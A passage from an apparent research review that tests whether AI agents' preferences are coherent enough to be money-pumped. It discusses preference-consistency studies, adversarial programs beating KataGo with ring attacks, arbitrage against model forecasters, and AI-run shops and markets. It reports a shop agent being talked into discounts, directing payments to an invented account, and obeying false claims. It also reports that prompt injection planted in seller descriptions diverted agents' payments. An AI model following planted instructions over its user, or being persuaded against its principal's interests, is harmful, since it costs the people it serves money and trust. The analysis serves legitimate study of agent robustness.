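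Consistency varied by subject. With reasoning, 89% of sequences about the value of human and animal life passed, but only 39% of those about personal freedom did. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training texts, which are sharper for religion and personal freedom than for saving lives. They also suggest using the test as a reward signal, which would be another kind of coherence penalty.

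### Longer reasoning and random error

Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became more random as the models reasoned for longer, which seems to be the opposite effect. But they compared long and short attempts by the same model, while Ajayi and colleagues compared a model with reasoning switched on and off. When Hägele and colleagues allowed models to reason more, the random share of errors fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. An unusually long attempt may be a sign that a model is struggling, even if allowing it to reason longer helps.

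Their measure doesn't detect preference cycles, but one of their experiments is relevant to the difference between a low training loss and consistent behaviour. They trained networks of several sizes to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. In training, each network predicted the next step from a point on the real optimizer's path. In testing, it followed its own predictions, so each mistake changed the starting point for the next step.

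The prediction loss fell steadily as the networks grew. On the networks' own paths, the consistent part of the error fell much faster than the random part, so the larger networks learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. Small errors accumulate unless something corrects them. If every step adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, the standard deviation after 100 steps is 10 millimetres. A low average loss per step therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will pursue a goal steadily over a long task.

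Hägele and colleagues also removed the answer options from questions about AI safety and let the models write freely. When asked a question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response on nearly every attempt. A forced choice might hide this variety by reducing every answer to one of two letters.

### Whether elicited preferences work as motives

The coherence argument predicts what an agent will do to bring about the outcomes it prefers, so a ranking that doesn't influence a model's other behaviour would be of little use to the argument. After fitting their scales, Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the rankings had such an influence. They told each model that it was competing to write an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation from Chinese, and that a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if its work won. The outcome came from the top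 third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged which piece of writing was better without seeing the promised outcome.

Across 8,400 pairs, the judges preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, leaving out ties. The 95% confidence interval ran from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the result is compatible with no effect. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

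The models could have written better. When Zhou and Ackerman added a passage to the prompt stressing the importance of the competition and the need to do well, the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time, and the improvement was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. With or without the passage, the prompt promised money for a treatment at a children's hospital. An agent that wanted the treatment funded, and could improve its chances by writing better, would have had a reason to do so without the passage.

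When winning would have funded a plainly harmful cause, the judges preferred a model's work to that of a model promised nothing in only 40.5% of comparisons. So the models didn't ignore what the sponsor would do, though they may have learned to resist harmful requests without ranking all outcomes on one scale.

This is good evidence that the fitted scales don't predict effort on writing tasks, but they may still predict other behavior. Developers might train a model to work equally hard no matter who benefits, even if its preferences affect what it recommends. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on their task performance.

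### What inconsistent answers could cost

Forced choices can reveal a cycle but not how much a trader could make from it. Asking for dollar values comes closer to measuring that. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked them to value flights, apartments and hotel rooms for that person. In some questions, the models estimated the most the person would pay for an item. In others, they saw two items with their prices and estimated how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

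Suppose a model estimates that a person would pay at most $300 for flight X and $240 for flight Y. If X costs $200 and Y costs $180, the person gains $100 in value from buying X and $60 from buying Y, so Y's price would have to fall by $40 to make the two offers equally good. If the model gives $10 when asked directly how far Y's price would have to fall, no single set of dollar values fits all three answers.

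An agent that acted on these answers could lose money. By the separate valuations, X is worth $60 more than Y, so the agent would pay $59 to exchange Y for X. By the direct comparison, X is worth only $30 more, so the agent would accept $31 to exchange X for Y. It would then have Y again and $28 less. To exploit it, a trader would have to know which kind of question the agent asks itself before each trade.

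Ford and colleagues repeated each question to separate persistent inconsistencies from random variation, then found the dollar values that best fit the average answers. The persistent inconsistencies were large, especially between the two kinds of question. The test assumes that an item's value to the person is its dollar value minus its price. The answers are also estimates of someone else's preferences, but a travel-booking system that acted on inconsistent estimates could still lose its user's money, whatever the model's own preferences.

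Economists measure such losses with the *money pump index*, which Echenique and colleagues proposed in 2011 for data on what people buy. In *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, Kader (2026) illustrates it with a consumer who buys two baskets of goods at different prices. The consumer first pays $11 for basket 1 when basket 2 would have cost $8. Later, after prices change, the consumer pays $9 for basket 2 when basket 1 would have cost $7. The first purchase indicates a preference for basket 1, and the second indicates a preference for basket 2.

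Swapping the purchases would have saved $3 the first time and $2 the second time. The consumer would have had the same two baskets for $15 instead of $20. The index is the total saving divided by the total spending:

$$\frac{3+2}{11+9}=25\%.$$

For a longer record of purchases, researchers average the index over all the cycles in it. This quickly becomes impractical as the record grows, because 25 purchases could contain more than a trillion cycles of length ten alone. Kader therefore estimates the average from random samples.

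The index measures how much a cycle costs, while the rate of cyclic triples measures how common cycles are. A model might lose almost nothing from many cycles among portfolios it values within a cent of each other, while another might lose a quarter of its budget to a single cycle. A researcher can't calculate the index from choices between pet parrots and legal rights, because those options have no prices.

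The answers also don't show whether a model would go through with the trades. Buchanan and Foster asked every question in a separate session so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. A trader would often deal with a model in a single conversation, where the model can see that it has already given up A. It might refuse to pay to get A back, or it might still accept each offer. To find out, someone has to offer it the trades in sequence.

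## Trained agents that were exploited in experiments and in use

People have beaten trained agents at games and taken goods and money from them, even though the agents did well by their training measure. Such a loss is a money pump if an agent with the same preferences would still have lost had it known the relevant facts, calculated well and ignored mere talk, because the structure of its preferences then caused the loss. Otherwise, the agent lost because of a false belief, poor skill or persuasion.

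### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by surrounding it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search procedure uses the network to look ahead. Researchers measure search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

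In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. But during its training, it could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies, while KataGo was not trained further.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. When the researchers prohibited such passes, this adversary lost all 1,000 games, so they trained another. The new one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. Training it took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

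| KataGo's visits per move | Ring adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million visits, one move takes more than an hour on a good home computer.

The adversary is a bad Go player that loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats amateurs. This cycle among players has nothing to do with KataGo's preferences, which are simple because its objective is to win. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy by studying its games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

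Game theorists also use the word "exploitability", but they mean how much an opponent tailored to a player can gain over the result of perfect play by both sides. For a player with policy $\pi$ in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss,

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}u(\pi',\pi)-v,$$

where $u(\pi',\pi)$ is the average payoff of an opponent with policy $\pi'$, and $v$ is what that opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. Suppose someone plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. If a win pays a dollar and a loss costs one, the opponent gains 25 cents a round. Perfect play by both sides would give zero, so the player's exploitability is 0.25.

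If a win in Go counts as 1 and a loss as 0, an opponent that takes each colour equally often would average 0.5 under perfect play, so exploitability can't exceed 0.5. If the games at 4,096 visits were split evenly between the colours, KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.473. It could be higher because a better adversary might exist.

An agent can have the highest possible exploitability even if no one can money-pump it. A rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses rock loses every round to paper, yet may consistently prefer winning to drawing and drawing to losing. An agent with cyclic preferences among cities could have an exploitability of zero in the same game by choosing among the three moves at random with equal probability. The ring adversary outplayed KataGo without money-pumping it.

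### Why strong average play left the weakness in place

KataGo loses to the ring attack because it misjudges the position. For most of the game, its network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate then drops sharply, often only one move before the adversary captures the ring. A correct estimate would have led to different moves without any change in KataGo's objective. KataGo loses less often with more search, which makes sense because looking further ahead corrects some of these mistakes.

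Self-play plausibly explains how such a large error survived. KataGo trains mostly on positions from games between two copies of itself. Neither copy plays the weak moves needed to surround a large ring, so these positions rarely decide a game and training rarely corrects the network's estimates of them. The $e/p$ bound allows a large error in positions this rare, and the adversary exploits it by steering nearly every game into one.

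Another possible explanation is KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods and so might fail to recognize a large ring as a single group. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that it reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits. With twice as many visits, it still lost 78% of its games to an adversary trained against it. They therefore regard self-play as a likely cause, though they did not test a program trained in another way.

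### What retraining achieved

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original adversary then won none of its 50 games against a retrained version that used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against that version when KataGo used 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

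Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo, which had received much more of this training. They also tried their own defence, alternately training KataGo to beat the latest adversary and the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the adversaries it had trained against, but not every new one.

| Defence | KataGo's visits | New adversary's win rate |
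|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions until December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions until May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The last two rows describe two different adversaries. The one that won 81% of games needed less than 5% as much computing as the final KataGo, but it won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. The one that won 42% needed 26% as much. Retraining therefore increased the computing that attacks needed and made them less reliable. Another adversary exploited a weakness unrelated to rings. It induced the December 2023 version to give away two stones for no reason and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

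Defending against an attack that doesn't change took relatively little computing. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to beat them. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure.

These results are a problem for one step in Yudkowsky's argument that capable agents will appear coherent. He expects that a flaw people can predict will be simple enough for optimization to remove. People can explain to a beginner how to avoid the ring attack, and the developers trained KataGo specifically to resist it, but new versions of the attack kept working. The variations look minor to human players, but what KataGo learned about one kind of ring did not carry over reliably to others. However, KataGo cannot examine and rewrite itself, so the experiments test only training and repair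 by developers. They also concern errors in judging positions, and inconsistent preferences might be easier or harder to remove.

### Arbitrage against AI forecasters

A Dutch book also works against an AI forecaster. The model in the rain example gave rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain 0.5, so it would pay the trader $1.10 for two one-dollar tickets, one on each outcome. Only one ticket would pay out, and the model would lose ten cents.

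Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this kind of *arbitrage*, a riskless profit from inconsistent prices, into a measure of inconsistency. They treat the model as a market maker whose prices move as the trader bets. If the model gives probability $p$ to an event and $q$ to its negation, the most the trader can guarantee is

$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)q}\right).$$

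For 0.6 and 0.5, this comes to about 0.01, or one cent on the scale they use. The profit is smaller than ten cents because the trader's bets push the probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45, where no riskless profit remains. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 are also ten percentage points away from summing to 1, but their score is 0.057. The measure penalizes errors more heavily when a probability is close to 0 or 1.

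Paleka and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, on ten kinds of logical relation. They asked each question separately and counted a set of answers as inconsistent if its score was at least 0.01. OpenAI's o1-mini, which they considered one of the best reasoning models at the time, gave inconsistent answers about an event and its negation for 58% of questions from forecasting websites and 52% of questions the researchers had generated from news articles.

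They then checked whether the more inconsistent forecasters were also less accurate. They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. In this table, a positive correlation means that more inconsistent forecasters were less accurate.

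| Consistency check | Forecasting websites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional probability check multiplies the probability of one event by the probability of a second event given the first, and compares the result with the probability that both happen. Models' scores on this check correlated closely with their accuracy on both sets of questions. Scores on the simplest check, which tests negation, did not, and on the news questions the models that handled negation more consistently tended to be slightly less accurate.

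The researchers compared only a small number of forecasters and left out any that did worse than always answering 50%. Some of the correlation also arises because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Models' error rates on a general knowledge test correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The correlations for the combined consistency score were only a little higher.

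A more direct test is to make a forecaster consistent and see whether it becomes more accurate. Paleka and colleagues did this with GPT-4o mini. For each question, they also asked the model a logically related one, calculated the consistent probabilities to which an arbitrageur would move the two answers, and reported the corrected answer. This reduced inconsistency on the kinds of check they corrected for, but it did not reliably improve consistency on other checks or make the forecasts more accurate.

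Training a forecasting model for accuracy seems to work better than removing its inconsistencies one at a time, which doesn't supply the knowledge that accurate forecasts require. The model that Chandak and colleagues trained for accuracy also became more consistent.

Of these weaknesses, inconsistent forecasts come closest to a money pump. A model that bought tickets at prices matching its stated probabilities would accept each trade and lose money whatever happened. But nobody placed such bets in the experiment, and the models answered each question without seeing their other answers. A model offered both tickets together might notice that the pair can't be worth $1.10.

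### A shop run by a language model

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had versions of Anthropic's language model Claude run a small shop for Anthropic's employees. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, chose products, set prices, kept notes and answered customers' messages, while Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves.

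The shop lost money for reasons that had little in common. Anthropic reports that a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It passed up about $85 before other expenses through poor business skill. For a time, it also told customers to pay into an account that it had made up, falsely believing that the account existed.

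Claudius lost the most money on metal cubes. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others then asked for metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without researching costs, then bought many cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. This resembles a money pump because the shop ended up with less money and nothing to show for it, but an agent with consistent preferences could make the same mistake if it was wrong about the cost.

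The discounts are harder to classify. Customers talked Claudius into issuing many discount codes, and it gave away some items, including a tungsten cube. It didn't need more information to see that it was giving up revenue. If it cared only about profit, customers persuaded it to act against its own aim. But if its training as a helpful assistant had also given it a preference for pleasing people, it got something in return for the cube. Anthropic suspects that this training caused many of the shop's problems, because the models made decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. On that view, customers took advantage of behaviour that training had rewarded.

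One episode does suggest unstable preferences. An employee pointed out that nearly all the shop's customers worked at Anthropic, so an employee discount made little sense. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. If a customer had charged it a fee for each change of policy, it would have paid twice to return to its original policy. Anthropic reports no such payments, and poor memory, which it lists among the first phase's main difficulties, could also explain the reversal.

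### What changed in the second phase

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It gave Claudius better research tools, a system for tracking customers, and a display of what it had paid for each item. It also instructed Claudius to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a loss became rare. This supports the view that false beliefs about costs had caused many of the earlier losses, although the model and the information it received changed at the same time.

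Anthropic also appointed a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive, partly to stop the indiscriminate discounts. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour Cash was built on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Forbidding discounts had not removed the tendency to give money away, which continued through refunds and credits. Similarly, an agent that learns to avoid one money pump might still be exploited by another.

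Employees kept looking for weaknesses. One proposed that the shop fix a price for onions to be delivered in January. Both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The agents were mistaken about the law, but even a legal contract would have been a gamble on the price of onions, not a sure loss. Another employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted to name the chief executive "Big Dawg". Claudius accepted this, and after a further suggestion to change the name to "Big Mihir", it announced that an employee called Mihir was now the actual chief executive. Others tried to buy gold bars below the market price, which would have let them resell the bars at a profit.

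Anthropic then let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the setup in their newsroom, and they also found ways to get things for free. According to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026), people there quickly manipulated the agent. None of this required finding a cycle in the agent's preferences. Bales points out that most exploitation relies on deception or power, and the shop's customers had no reason to try anything more complicated.

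### AI buyers in a simulated market

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, studied markets in which language models act for both buyers and sellers. They simulated restaurants and building contractors, using invented customers and businesses. A buyer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid for one. Its score was

$$\text{value}\times\text{fit}-\text{price},$$

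where fit is 1 if the purchase meets all the customer's requirements and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants a dish that costs $10 on average and a table outdoors. The agent scores 11 if it buys the dish for $9 at a restaurant with outdoor seating, and −9 if it pays the same at one without.

When the researchers gave the agents the three most suitable businesses directly, the best models came close to the highest possible total score. But when the agents had to search for themselves, raising the number of results from 3 to 100 lowered the total score in the restaurant market by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The agents could have avoided this loss by ignoring the extra results, so they followed a worse strategy than one available to them. Bansal and colleagues suspect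 that conversations with unsuitable businesses cluttered the agents' input and made a poor early offer more likely.

Depending on the model and the market, agents chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. This resembles the bias toward one answer position that Buchanan and Foster found in choices between portfolios. It costs the customer nothing if the offers are equally good, but it can be expensive if the best one arrives late. The bias led to bad purchases rather than a cycle of trades because each agent was there only to buy.

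The researchers also let businesses put false or manipulative text in their descriptions. Some claimed awards they hadn't won or made up satisfied customers, and others warned of food poisoning at competing restaurants. The most aggressive used *prompt injection*, text disguised as instructions to the agent, such as an order to always choose a particular restaurant. Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of these. GPT-4o and two smaller models with public parameters were much more vulnerable, and prompt injection often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. Fake awards work by creating a false belief, while prompt injection is closer to persuasion, since it gets the agent to follow the seller's orders instead of the customer's.

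### Deployments in 2026

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded employees' real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and then separate Claude agents bargained for them without consulting them again. The market whose deals were honored produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic ran three more markets with the same people for comparison. In two of the four markets, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

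Sellers represented by Opus received an average of $2.68 more for the same item than sellers represented by Haiku, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was only $12. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. People rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, at 4.06 for Haiku and 4.05 for Opus on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

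The people with Haiku agents did worse because their agents bargained less well. If the bicycle's owner would have accepted $30, selling it for $38 still left the owner better off than keeping it, so this was not a money pump. One Opus or Haiku agent also bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The interviews had lasted less than ten minutes, so most likely nobody had told the agent that he already had one.

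Andon Labs has since put AI agents in charge of businesses open to the public. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes its San Francisco shop, where an agent called Luna handles hiring, stock and prices. Most of the mistakes reported there and elsewhere involve stock. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) gives one in its title. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of an agent that, without being tricked, ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove and, when its fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

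### How many of the losses were money pumps

Sorting the cases by their most likely cause gives the following.

| Loss or weakness | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| KataGo's lost games | False belief about the position |
| Inconsistent forecasts | Structure of the stated probabilities, but nobody traded on it |
| Metal cubes sold below cost | False belief about costs |
| Payments sent to an invented account | False belief |
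| Discounts and free goods | Persuasion |
| Mihir's election as chief executive | Persuasion, using a false claim |
| Payments diverted by planted instructions | Persuasion |
| Payments won by fake awards and reviews | False belief |
| Refusal to take up the $100 offer | Poor skill |
| Worse purchases with more search results | Poor skill |
| Worse prices for users of Haiku | Poor skill |
| Unusable eggs and unsuitable tomatoes | Poor skill |

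None of the losses that occurred is clearly a strict money pump. The forecasts would allow one if a model traded at its stated probabilities, and the shop's reversals on discounts might have allowed another. Some classifications are uncertain, because what looked like susceptibility to persuasion could have been a preference for pleasing customers. Even then, the giveaways would be evidence of an unexpected preference rather than of cyclic preferences.

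This count is weak evidence of how often a money pump would work. If a pump succeeds with probability $q$ on each independent attempt, the chance that $n$ attempts all fail is $(1-q)^n$, which is about 5% when $q$ is 0.03 and $n$ is 100. A hundred recorded failures would be good evidence that the success rate was below about 3%. But these reports describe no attempts to lead an agent round a preference cycle, so $n$ is zero and they rule out no success rate. Employees who wanted free snacks could ask for them, so they had no need for a money pump. To estimate the money pump index, researchers would need records of an agent's repeated purchases at different prices, which stories about individual mistakes do not provide.

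How often the other losses occur is also uncertain. Anthropic's employees were trying to trip up the shop. Ordinary customers might do so less often, and professional fraudsters might be more persistent. Writers also tend to report the 120 eggs and leave out the orders that made sense. The Go experiments and the simulated market give rates, but only for particular programs under particular conditions.

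We also cannot assume that the results hold for later models. Between the two phases of Project Vend, Anthropic changed the model, its tools and its instructions, and employees grew tired of asking for discounts, so the improvement in the second phase has several possible causes. Different weaknesses can also change at different rates. In the simulated market, Sonnet 4.5 was the most resistant to manipulation, yet in some conditions it accepted the first offer every time.
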